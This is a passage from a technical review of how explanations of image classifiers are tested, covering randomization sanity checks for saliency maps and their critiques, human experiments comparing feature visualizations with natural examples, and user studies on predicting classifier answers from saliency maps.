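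In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues removed the multiplication from Integrated Gradients to see how much of a map comes from the picture. On an Inception network, the maps without the multiplier looked random from the third randomized layer on, and their SSIM with the original map was about half that of the standard version. The researchers recommend that users compare both versions.

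They also ran the cascade on BERT, a language model they had trained to judge whether a movie review is positive. BERT represents each word piece as a long list of numbers, and they added up the scores over each list. Positive and negative scores cancel in the sum, so little of the input's structure remains, and the explanations became dissimilar with or without the multiplier. Kokhlikyan and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are more sensitive to the weights for text than for images. However, their main comparison uses SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. They also computed rank correlations, which were close to zero for both, so at least part of the difference comes from the choice of measure.

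### Tasks on which Guided Backpropagation passes

Because the digit is the only object in an MNIST image, a random network's saliency map may well highlight it, as a trained network's map should. Yona and Greenfeld argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that similar maps from the two networks may therefore reflect the task and not the method. They suspected the same of ImageNet, where most photographs show one centered object.

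Their proposal is to run the comparison over several tasks. Write $E(x; M)$ for the map of picture $x$ under network $M$, $M_t$ for a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ for a random network. The effect of training on the map is then

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(E(x; M_t) - E(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(t \mid x)$$

The original test is the special case that includes only natural tasks. Yona and Greenfeld call the task a confounder, a common cause that distorts a comparison. That term seems too strong, because the test already uses the same picture for both networks. The task matters because it determines what the trained network has learned, and therefore how much its map should differ from a random network's.

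They then designed tasks for which they knew what a correct map should show. In one, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each MNIST digit. One network learned to name the added shape and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy. For the same picture, the two networks' Guided Backpropagation maps highlighted different objects, and neither looked like the map of a random network.

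Another task used pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon. The label depended only on the photograph from one group of classes, which included espresso. After training, a network reached about 77% accuracy, and its maps highlighted the espresso alone. The maps of a random network, and of the same network before this training, highlighted both photographs. The plain gradient gave the same results, so Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason in the test to prefer it to Guided Backpropagation.

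Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists of example maps, which they compared by eye. The examples compare whole networks, so they don't test whether the maps depend on the later layers. Guided Backpropagation had failed the randomization test because its maps hardly do. Its maps do depend on the early layers, and a network trained to ignore baboons may stop responding to them well before its last layers, so the maps could differ between networks even if the later layers had no effect on them. To test the effect of the later layers on the new tasks, one would randomize only the last layer of the trained network, or use the same network to produce a map for a second class.

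### Noise gets the best scores

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, questioned the similarity scores themselves. Several of them had developed Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP). SSIM compares a patch of one map with the same patch of another. With $m_1$ and $m_2$ for the means of the two patches, $v_1$ and $v_2$ for their variances and $c$ for their covariance, the score is

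$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2m_1m_2 + C_1}{m_1^2 + m_2^2 + C_1}\times\frac{2c + C_2}{v_1 + v_2 + C_2}$$

The first factor compares the average brightness of the patches and the second compares their patterns. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that depend on the range of the values. If the patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero. With variances of 0.05 and a $C_2$ of 0.0009, a common choice for values between 0 and 1, the second factor becomes

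$$\frac{0.0009}{0.05 + 0.05 + 0.0009} \approx 0.009$$

A low similarity score after randomization counts in a method's favor, so a method that returns pure noise does almost as well as possible. Binder and colleagues proved that, as long as the covariance is not negative, SSIM is closest to zero when the covariance is zero. They proved similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between maps, so switching to either measure doesn't solve the problem.

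This matters for real methods because noise can hide a method's failure. Suppose a method draws a pattern with variance 0.01 that does not depend on the weights, and adds noise with variance 0.04 that is different for every network. Each patch then has variance 0.05, and the covariance between the two patches is 0.01. The second factor is $0.0209/0.1009 \approx 0.21$, which looks like a clear change. Without the noise, the same pattern gives a score of 1, and the failure is obvious.

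In deep ReLU networks, gradients behave much like noise, an effect known as gradient shattering. Binder and colleagues think this is why noisy gradient maps score best on the test. But the same network and picture always give the same gradient map, so the map changes in the test because the weights do. The plain gradient therefore passes the test legitimately, but its lower SSIM is no evidence that it reflects the model better than a smoother method does.

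Randomization may also add noise. Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured infidelity, which is high when a map poorly predicts how much the output changes when the picture changes. For standard Integrated Gradients, they used the whole difference between the picture and the baseline as the change. On Inception, infidelity rose from 2.8 to more than 1,200 after they randomized the last layer and the block below it. They suspect that random weights make the network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier, depending on how the weights are drawn. If so, part of the drop in similarity comes from noise in the random network.

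### What the random layers leave in place

Binder and colleagues' second argument is about the order of the cascade, which starts at the output and so leaves the lower layers with their trained weights for most of the test. At any such stage, the network is $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower, trained layers and $g$ is the upper, randomized ones. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, the output cannot respond to it either, whatever $g$ is. A faithful map must therefore give that pixel a score of zero both before and after the randomization, which makes the two maps more alike.

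To illustrate this, they kept the trained weights of VGG-16 up to layer 12, randomized all higher layers five times and drew LRP maps for three photographs. The outline of a fish and the edge of a golf ball stayed relevant in the randomized versions, while a lake surface and a lawn stayed irrelevant. Uniform areas like these already had little influence on the activations at layer 12.

Regions that strongly activate the lower layers also tend to stay prominent. Consider one neuron with random weights, drawn from a normal distribution around zero, and two groups of inputs to it. There are $n_L$ large activations and $n_S$ small ones, and every large one is at least $K$ times as big as every small one. If the large group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small group's total exceeds it is at most

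$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

This is about 3% for groups of equal size and $K = 10$, and about 9% if there are nine times as many small activations. Binder and colleagues put measured activations from three trained ImageNet classifiers into the formula and also got rather low probabilities. The proof covers a single neuron, and the evidence that the effect carries through a whole network comes from example maps.

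Skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, preserve even more. When the researchers randomized one convolutional layer near the top of ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. The LRP map hardly changed, as expected when the network's outputs had hardly changed. This is a good objection to the layer-by-layer version of the test, but it has less force against the cascade, which starts by replacing the layer that computes the class scores.

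These arguments explain why a faithful map can keep its outlines, but they give less reason for it to keep its signs, because with new random weights a strongly active region is as likely to count against a class as for it. Binder and colleagues agree that the mismatch is worst when researchers compare absolute values. The arguments also do not explain Nie and colleagues' finding that Guided Backpropagation produces nearly the same map for two different classes in a trained network, since that experiment involved no randomization.

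### Occlusion tests give a different order

Binder and colleagues began with the puzzle that the randomization test can rank methods differently from a test of faithfulness. If a map is faithful, hiding the regions it marks as important should lower the class score quickly. They replaced the 30 regions with the highest average score in each map, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy of the photograph. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three classifiers (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0). Guided Backpropagation and several variants of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on this test, although Guided Backpropagation does worse than all three on the randomization test.

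Both results can be right because, as Yona and Greenfeld pointed out, most ImageNet photographs show one object. A map that marks this object marks the regions whose removal lowers the score, even if the map would look the same for any other class. An engineer could use Guided Backpropagation to see which part of such a photograph the network relies on, but not to learn why the network scored one class higher than another. A fairer test would use photographs with two labeled objects and measure the score of each class separately.

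Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the occlusion test has weaknesses too, since a partly blurred photograph is unlike the pictures a classifier is normally given, and hiding the regions differently would give different numbers. They still prefer it in one respect, because it examines the trained network, whereas the cascade examines networks that nobody would use.

### A requirement or a ranking

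Adebayo and colleagues offered the test only as a way to rule out methods for particular tasks. On that reading, passing is necessary but not sufficient for a method to be suitable, and most of the objections do not count against this claim. The noise argument shows that a bad method can pass, which is consistent with passing being necessary. The argument about the lower layers is more serious because it shows that a good method can get a high similarity score. However, it implies only that a faithful map may change less than expected, not that it may stay the same.

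Binder and colleagues accept most of this. They write that their results do not contradict the claim that changing the parameters should change the explanation. They conclude that researchers should use the similarity score only as a yes-or-no test of whether randomization has any effect, not to compare two methods that both pass.

The wording also became milder. The abstract of the 2022 version says that people often overestimate the test and treat it as the "sole criterion" for choosing a method. In the conference version, Binder and colleagues (2023) warn only against treating it as a "primary criterion". They also added a warning that tuning a saliency method's settings to do well on the test may lead to choosing the noisier settings.

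### Two repaired versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues proposed two modified tests in a workshop paper, *Sanity Checks Revisited*, and examined them at greater length in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Two of the researchers, Weber and Lapuschkin, had also worked on the critique by Binder and colleagues.

The first version, Smooth MPRT (Smooth Model Parameter Randomisation Test), reduces the noise in the maps before comparing them. It makes $N$ copies of the picture, adds a little random noise to each, and computes a map for every copy with both the trained and the randomized network. It then averages each network's maps and compares the two averages. It also randomizes the network from the bottom up, so that the trained features disappear first. The researchers recommend 50 copies because the scores change little beyond that number.

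If noise caused the gradient methods' good scores, averaging should worsen those scores the most, and it did. Their SSIM after randomization rose strongly, while that of Guided Backpropagation and one LRP variant barely changed. But the largest SSIM gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Removing the noise closed about a tenth of the gap in these experiments, so most of the difference between the methods must have another source. Hedström and colleagues also grant that noisiness may be a real property of a method. If it is, a test that removes the noise scores maps that users don't see.

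The second version, Efficient MPRT, does without similarity scores. It randomizes the whole network at once and asks whether the map has become more disordered. To measure disorder, it sorts the map's values into bins and computes the entropy $\xi = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$. With $e$ for the original map and $\hat{e}$ for the map after randomization, the score is

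$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

A map of ten pixels, with eight in one bin and one in each of two others, has an entropy of 0.64. If the pixels are split four, three and three after randomization, the entropy is 1.09 and the score is 0.70. The test needs only two maps per picture, and researchers can run it without having to choose which layer to randomize first or how to scale the maps.

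However, Efficient MPRT does not take into account where the relevance is in the image, because its bins record only how many pixels have each value. If randomization moved all the relevance from a bird to the sky and left the spread of values unchanged, the score would be zero, the same as if the map had not changed. Efficient MPRT therefore measures something different from the original test, and a low score does not show that a map does not depend on the weights.

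The two tests also rank the methods differently. Efficient MPRT places Guided Backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original finding. It ranks a purely random map lower than the original test does, which is an improvement, but in some settings it ranks Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a variant of LRP slightly below the random map.

To find out which test is more reliable, Hedström and colleagues applied small and large disturbances to the pictures and the networks. A reliable test should give stable results under small disturbances and react to large ones, and they scored each test on this from 0 to 1. They compared the tests in 16 settings, each a combination of dataset, network and group of saliency methods. One of the new versions scored highest in every setting. The largest gain was 0.14, on MNIST. On ImageNet no gain exceeded 0.051, and one was 0.001. No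 test scored above 0.74 in any setting.

The maps from all ten saliency methods, including Guided Backpropagation, changed to some degree when the researchers completely randomized the network, so all ten methods pass the yes-or-no test. But this is a weak requirement. Guided Backpropagation still fails the stricter one, that the map change when only the last layer is random. An engineer who wants to know why a network chose one class over another needs a method that meets the stricter requirement.

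### The test in 2026

Researchers still run the cascade on new methods and architectures. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) applies it to two convolutional classifiers and a vision transformer, a network that splits the picture into patches and passes information between them. It scores the maps by rank correlation and HOG. On the transformer, the map from a standard form of LRP still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original map after full randomization, the highest of all the methods.

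The paper also describes a way to compare the backward computation itself. It treats a saliency map as the sum of many paths from the output back to the pixels, and uses the Hellinger distance to measure how far the distributions of these paths differ between two networks. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no path in common. It jumped at the first randomized layer and stayed close to its value for two completely random networks, even where the maps remained similar. The computation behind the map therefore depends on the weights, but much of that dependence disappears when the paths are added up into pixels. This may help someone who wants to improve the method, but a person looking at the finished map still cannot see the difference, and the paper accepts that the maps themselves still fail the randomization test.

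Other researchers use the randomization test as one of several. In *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) ran 168 randomization checks on a small transformer for medical images. Angelakis also measured stability and how the output changed when parts of the image were missing, and treated no single score as decisive. The transformer produces its own map, which gives each of 196 patches a positive score, and the scores sum to one.

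For maps of this kind, the choice of similarity measure can decide the result. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers, and lists of positive numbers already point in roughly the same direction. If the scores in two unrelated maps vary around their average by a fifth of that average, the cosine similarity is about $1/(1 + 0.2^2) \approx 0.96$. A researcher who looked only at this number would conclude that randomization had hardly changed the map. Another common measure, the share of the top 10% of patches that two maps have in common, would be about 0.1 for the same two maps, the level expected by chance.

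## Experiments in which people predict a unit's response from its feature visualization

The randomization tests compare saliency maps with one another, without human viewers. Researchers tested feature visualizations by showing people the synthetic images made for a unit and asking them to predict how the unit would respond to new photographs. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran what they believed was the first such experiment on units in the middle of a convolutional neural network (CNN). They included natural examples as a simple baseline and were surprised that people predicted better with these than with the synthetic images.

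### The two-choice task

In each trial, a person sees two sets of reference images for one unit, usually nine that activate it strongly and nine that activate it least. Between the sets are two new photographs, the query images, one from the top of the unit's range of activations and one from the bottom. The person has to pick the one from the top, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The person also rates their confidence from 1 to 3, and the computer records their response time. Borowski and colleagues told participants without a technical background that the reference images were the favorites and non-favorites of a computer program, so they didn't need to know what a unit is.

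Prediction is a fair test because a claim about what a unit detects implies that some images should activate it more than others. If a unit detects dogs' heads, a photograph of a dog should activate it more than a photograph of a teapot, and a person who has learned this from the reference images should choose the dog. A striking but uninformative visualization would not help people choose correctly. Borowski and colleagues used photographs as the query images because explanations are usually meant to show how a network treats natural pictures.

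The percentage of correct answers overstates what people know, since half of all guesses are right. Suppose a person knows the answer in a share $k$ of the trials and guesses in the rest. The expected accuracy is then

$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 2p - 1$$

Under this simple model, 82% accuracy means the person knew the answer in 64% of trials, and 60% accuracy means they knew it in 20%.

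The task tests only part of what it could mean to understand a unit. A person can pick the right photograph because it resembles the references overall, without knowing which part of it the unit responds to. Someone who can tell the two ends of a unit's range apart may be unable to predict the responses in between, and may not know what the network uses the unit for. Borowski and colleagues also point out that the task does not show whether visualizations help with other uses, such as comparing two networks.

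### Natural examples against synthetic images

In Experiment I, Borowski and colleagues tested ten people who were familiar with CNNs, in a darkened room with unlimited time per trial. The trials covered 45 units of GoogLeNet, the network that Olah and colleagues had visualized in 2017. The researchers chose 36 units at random and nine because their visualizations looked easy to interpret. They made the synthetic images with Olah and colleagues' software and settings, and took the natural examples from the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set.

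Participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic references, 92% with natural ones, and close to 50% with none. So the visualizations carried information about the units, but with natural examples people were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

In Experiment II, the researchers showed 80 randomly chosen units to 23 people (ten experts and 13 others) and varied the number of reference images. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later repeated the basic comparison online with 260 paid participants, half of whom saw synthetic references and half natural ones.

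| Experiment | Reference images per trial | Correct with synthetic | Correct with natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment I, 10 people | 9 strongest and 9 weakest | 82% | 92% |
| Experiment II, 23 people | 1 strongest | 64% | 73% |
| Experiment II, 23 people | 9 strongest and 9 weakest | 72% | 91% |
| Online repeat, 260 people | as in Experiment I | 65% | 84% |

The margins of error (two standard errors) are between 2 and 5 percentage points, so people were clearly more accurate with natural examples. Extra reference images also helped more when they were natural. Across experiments with the same setup, accuracy varies from 65% to 82% with synthetic images and from 84% to 92% with natural ones. The online repeat used a subset of the units from Experiment I, yet accuracy with synthetic images was only 65%, so the 82% in Experiment I may not be typical.

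In Experiment I, Borowski and colleagues found only a small advantage for hand-picked units. The advantage was significant when they pooled the two kinds of reference image, but not for either kind alone. This comparison addresses the concern that published visualizations may look informative because researchers publish the best ones. Participants also predicted the responses of hand-picked units better from natural examples than from feature visualizations.

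Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic images were. On a scale from −100 to +100, the average rating was near zero. A few people called the images exhausting to understand, and four said that their first feeling was more reliable than careful study. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right answer and couldn't explain how.

Some units were hard to predict with one kind of reference image and easy with the other. For one unit, four of the ten participants in Experiment I answered correctly with synthetic references and nine with natural ones. For another unit, the reverse was true. These figures are noisy, with ten answers per unit, but they fit Olah and colleagues' suggestion that people should look at both kinds of image together.

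The gap may exist because the optimization goes too far. The synthetic images activated their units about ten times as strongly as the natural examples did, so they show a unit in a state that no photograph produces. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimization when the activation matched that of the photographs, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

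### Predicting the effect of hiding part of a picture

The basic task can't settle whether synthetic images isolate the cause of an activation, which is Olah and colleagues' main claim for them. The unit in the earlier example responds to birds, which often sit on branches in photographs. A person who wrongly believes that it responds to branches will still choose a photograph of a bird on a branch over one of a teapot. Several reviewers and listeners raised the question of causes when Borowski and colleagues presented their results, and Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed their 2021 experiment to answer it.

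The researchers took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering part of it. The square was 90 pixels wide (40% of the picture's width and about 16% of its area) and had the average color of the pixels beneath it. The researchers tried every position, then placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more strongly. If the unit responds to birds, the right answer is the copy in which the bird is visible.

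The experiment covered 18 units of GoogLeNet, two from each of its nine main blocks. It involved 323 online participants, two experts (the first authors of the paper) and more than 12,000 trials, of which 7,350 entered the analysis after quality checks. Each online participant saw one of five kinds of reference:

- nine synthetic images;
- nine natural examples;
- a mixture of five natural and four synthetic images;
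- natural examples blurred everywhere except in the patch that activates the unit most;
- no references at all.

Zimmermann and colleagues report that participants shown synthetic reference images were 67% accurate (68% in the abstract). Accuracy was between 66% and 67% with natural, mixed and blurred references, and 60% without references. The four kinds of reference did not differ significantly from one another, but each was significantly better than none. The two experts scored 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants and showed the same pattern.

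People can score above 50% without references because a network trained to recognize objects tends to respond to the main object in a picture. The researchers found that always choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden was right in 63% of the trials, as was always choosing the copy whose hidden patch had less contrast. For the first rule, three of the researchers judged by eye where the main object was, and 63% is their average score. The majority of their three judgments was right in about 70% of the trials, slightly more than the average participant managed with any kind of reference, although three pooled judgments have an advantage over one person's.

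The result counts against the claim that synthetic images give people special insight into what causes a unit to respond, but it doesn't show that natural examples do this better. The large lead that natural examples had in the basic task disappeared in the occlusion task, where both query images show the same scene and participants gain nothing by matching the photograph's general subject to the references. Part of that lead may therefore have come from such matching, which is easier between two photographs than between a photograph and a synthetic image.

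The occlusion task may also be too insensitive to distinguish good references from mediocre ones. The blurred references showed which patch mattered in each example, yet they didn't help more than the others. A square of fixed size can't precisely cover a small or oddly shaped feature, and for some pictures the two squares changed the activation by similar amounts. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two activations differed more. It also varied a lot between units. People did well on a unit that responded to something yellow and black, but for most units they were at or just above chance whatever references they saw.

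People can score similarly on average but decide in different ways, so Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether participants agreed on individual trials. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was at most 0.40. People who saw synthetic images agreed with one another less than people who saw natural examples, perhaps because photographs are more familiar and viewers notice the same things in them.

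### Better-looking visualizations

Olah and colleagues tuned their recipe on GoogLeNet, and it works poorly on many later networks. Images better suited to those networks might help people more. Fel, Boissin and colleagues proposed a new recipe called MACO and tested it with people in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023).

Like the older method, MACO treats a picture as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its bright and dark stripes lie. If the brightness along a row of pixels is $r\cos(2\pi f x + \varphi)$, changing $\varphi$ moves the stripes sideways without changing their contrast. A sharp outline appears where many waves turn from dark to bright together, so the phases largely determine where the outlines are. Experiments on human vision suggest that people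 recognize objects mainly by phase.

Fel and colleagues applied the older recipe to a vision transformer and found that the images put far more energy into fine waves than photographs do. This is why they look like noise. MACO rules it out by fixing every magnitude at its average over the ImageNet photographs. The search then runs over the phases alone:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|\,\big]$$

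Here $\mathcal{F}$ splits a picture into waves, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ puts it back together, and $a$ is the activation of the unit. The random transformation $\tau$ crops the picture and adds a little noise, so the method favors patterns that still activate the unit after both changes. An optional mask fades out the areas that received only weak gradients during the search.

Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people online and randomly assigned each to one of four conditions: images from the older recipe, MACO images with the mask, MACO images without it, or no images. They used the occlusion task but changed where the squares went. In a pilot study, they had placed the squares as Zimmermann and colleagues did, and people without visualizations were right 83% of the time because one square often covered only background. In the main study, that square covered another object or a different part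 of the same object. Every participant completed 57 trials, one for each combination of 19 classes and three networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer). The researchers excluded from the analysis 17 people who had scored significantly below chance.

People did significantly better with MACO images than with images from the older recipe or with none. The mask made no significant difference. Fel and colleagues report the effects as differences in log-odds. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, and they double when the log-odds rise by 0.69. Compared with no images, the difference was 0.69 for MACO with the mask and 0.92 without it. Someone who would be right 60% of the time without images has odds of 1.5. Doubling them gives odds of 3, or 75% correct, and the larger effect gives about 79%.

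Fel and colleagues conclude that the older recipe does not help people understand these networks, because its results did not differ significantly from those of the control group, which saw no images. That conclusion may be too strong. MACO with the mask was 0.69 above the control group and 0.43 above the older recipe, so the older recipe was 0.26 above the control group. For the person who starts at 60%, that is a rise to about 66%, almost the same as the rise from 60% to 67% in the 2021 experiment. The study was probably too small to confirm an effect of this size after correction for multiple comparisons.

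MACO produced the best result for synthetic images in these experiments, but Fel and colleagues did not test natural examples, so their study does not show whether MACO images are as useful as photographs. They also tested only output units, each of which stands for a class such as "peacock" or "broccoli". An engineer already knows the names of these classes, and the word "broccoli" would probably have helped participants at least as much as a picture of it. Feature visualization is more valuable for units in the middle of a network, which have no names.

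Making the images look natural can also lower their class score. When Fel and colleagues removed the cropping and the noise from MACO on one transformer, the average score rose from about 5 to nearly 12, but the images became less like photographs of their class. The researchers acknowledge that a realistic image is not necessarily a good explanation, and that a visualization may have to depart from the statistics of photographs to expose a spurious cue.

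### Larger and newer networks

GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and there were reasons to hope that later networks would be easier to interpret. Networks trained on more data make decisions more like those of people, perhaps because they rely on the same features. A larger network also has more units, so each feature may have its own unit. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this hope on nine networks with the basic two-choice task.

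The smallest network was GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million pictures collected from the web. The researchers drew 84 units at random from each network, and 30 people judged each unit. They collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks.

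Using the settings that suit GoogLeNet for every network would have made the comparison unfair, so they wrote a procedure that chooses two settings separately for each unit. It stops the optimization once progress levels off, and it looks for the strongest push toward varied images that still lets the images activate the unit at least as much as any ImageNet photograph does. They made no synthetic images for the two vision transformers because they found no method they considered sound.

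With natural examples, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for all nine networks. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer were harder. People did better with natural examples than with synthetic images for all seven networks for which the researchers had both. One of these was a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, which other researchers had expected to yield cleaner visualizations. People did significantly better with its synthetic images than with those of the ordinary ResNet-50, but still far worse than with natural examples.

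Before the main study, Zimmermann and colleagues decided that a difference of 10 percentage points would matter in practice and chose the number of units on that basis, so the experiment could have missed smaller differences. The networks also differed in several respects at once, and all were small by later standards. The evidence rules out a large, automatic gain from scale within the range tested.

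With natural examples, people who felt confident in an answer were right more often than people who did not, for almost all the networks. With synthetic images, this held for two networks at most. Confidence was therefore a poor guide to whether a viewer had understood a synthetic image, which matters for anyone who uses such images in an audit.

### Less extreme photographs

All the accuracies above come from query images at the far ends of a unit's activation range. Borowski and colleagues chose these images to measure the best performance people could reach, and warned that the figures might not hold for less extreme images. Most images a network processes are less extreme, because ordinary photographs activate a given unit moderately or not at all.

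Zimmermann and colleagues repeated part of their 2023 experiment with harder queries for ResNet-50 and for a version of it trained on web pictures. They kept the same references but drew the query images from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy with natural examples fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, where a photograph still activates the unit more than 99% of others do, and it kept falling at each lower percentile. Accuracy with synthetic images fell close to 50% at the 99th percentile, and the researchers did not test them at the lower ones.

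A unit might respond to one kind of thing at the top of its range and to something else below it, which would make the harder task unfair. The researchers checked the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapers off smoothly, with no second peak at the top of the range. This makes such a switch less likely, but several kinds of image can still combine into a smooth distribution. Either way, people who had studied a unit's strongest images could recognize other images near the top but had little idea of how the unit behaves elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues analyzed mathematically how much one can learn about a unit from its maximum.

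The units that were easiest to predict with extreme pictures did not reliably stay easy in the harder test. People's accuracy on a unit with extreme pictures was not strongly related to how much their accuracy dropped, so an auditor can't use the easy test to find the units that people understand well in general.

### The cost of asking people

GoogLeNet, an old and fairly small network, has roughly seven thousand units. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of them would take more than 200,000 responses and cost around $25,000. They published their data as ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability so that others could develop an automated measure that estimates how well people would predict a unit's response. With such a measure, engineers could compare whole networks or train a network to have units that people can interpret.

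The researchers tested two simple measures that might predict a unit's score. One was how concentrated the activation is in one part of the picture, on the theory that people find a compact feature more easily. The other was how rarely the unit responds, since a specialized unit might be easier to recognize. Neither was reliably related to how well people had done. Even a measure that matched the existing data would need new tests with people once engineers began training networks to score well on it, because a network could learn to do so without becoming any easier to understand.

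### Experts, and units with several meanings

Most of the participants were not researchers, but the available evidence suggests that expertise makes little difference. Experts and others performed about equally well in Experiment II, and the researchers who ran the 2021 study did only slightly better than the people they had recruited online. However, Experiment II compared only ten experts with 13 others, so it could have missed a moderate difference. None of the experiments reproduced how researchers work, either. A researcher may spend days on one unit, look at its connections to other units, and test guesses with new pictures. The experiments measure what a person learns from a set of images in a few seconds, and a visualization could still be a useful source of ideas for someone who goes on to check them.

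Another objection is that single units may be the wrong thing to visualize. Many units, like the GoogLeNet channel that responds to cats, foxes and cars, respond to several unrelated things. If networks store their features in combinations of units, images made for a single unit will confuse people however good the method is. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledged that they assumed in their 2023 study that features line up with single units. They argued that this assumption can't be entirely wrong, because people score above chance, but granted that this does not exclude other ways of storing features.

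The objection may explain why people do badly on some units with any kind of reference image. It explains less well why natural examples beat synthetic images in the basic task, because both kinds of image came from the same units. Borowski and colleagues suggested also running the task on combinations of units, which would show whether synthetic images do better when what they depict has a single meaning.

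## Experiments in which people predict a classifier's answers from its saliency maps

A saliency map explains a classifier's final answer, so researchers can test the map without assuming that single units have meaning. They have used three tasks that are easy to confuse. In a prediction task, people predict the classifier's answer for a new picture. In an error-spotting task, they see its answer and decide whether it is right. In a joint task, they classify the picture themselves, with the classifier's answer as advice.

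Predicting a classifier's answer, judging whether that answer is right, and naming what is in the image oneself are different tasks, and a good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the others. Suppose a classifier calls every animal on snow a wolf. A person who has noticed this can predict that it will call a husky on snow a wolf. A person who knows dogs can name the husky without advice and see that the classifier's answer is wrong, but may have no idea why the classifier gave it.

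### Predicting the output for a new picture

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a VGG16 network would report a cat or a horse in a photograph. For each of 14 test photographs, participants saw 12 similar training photographs with the network's results, which were six correct detections, three missed animals and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw a saliency map for each training photograph, made with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, but nobody saw a map for the test photograph.

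Participants who saw saliency maps predicted the network's answers correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't (p = 0.045). Over 14 photographs, this difference is less than one extra correct answer per person. Showing the network's class scores made no significant difference. The researchers chose photographs of medium difficulty because pilot participants found clear cases easy and borderline ones almost unpredictable.

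Participants had the most trouble predicting the network's mistakes. The network was right on only six of the 14 photographs, but participants expected it to be right 67% of the time. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4% of the correct detections, 46.9% of the false alarms and 36.7% of the misses. The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for false alarms and misses, 49.2% and 43.8%, which seem to cover only the participants who saw maps. If so, those without maps scored about 45% and 30%, and the two groups hardly differed on correct detections. The maps would then have helped only with mistakes, mainly misses, and participants who saw them would still have predicted fewer than half of the mistakes. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design does not support firm comparisons between types of result.

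The maps changed what people noticed. Parts of the animal, such as legs and ears, made up 84% of the features that participants with maps named, compared with 55% for participants without maps, who mentioned background and color more often. This focus on parts can mislead people when the network depends on contrast or lighting, because a map cannot assign these to particular pixels.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) found a much larger benefit in one setting and none in another. Participants studied five pictures with the classifier's answers and maps, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. They saw no maps while predicting, because a map can reveal the answer. Each participant did this three times. The researchers showed one control group maps of visually striking regions, computed without the classifier, to check whether any map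 would help by making people look more carefully.

Each participant worked on one of three pairs of classes:

- Huskies and wolves, with a classifier that went by the background (snow or grass).
- Leaves from two plant families that differ in details such as veins and edges, which few laypeople know.
- Kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, which a standard ResNet-50 often confuses.

For the huskies and the foxes, the classifier was wrong on half of the pictures, so someone who always named the animal correctly would score 50%. About 30 people took part in each condition for each pair. The table gives the average accuracy over the three tests, and an asterisk marks results significantly better than those with no map.

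| Map during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Striking regions (control) | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8%* | 60.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4%* | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0%* | 85.0%* | 55.6% |
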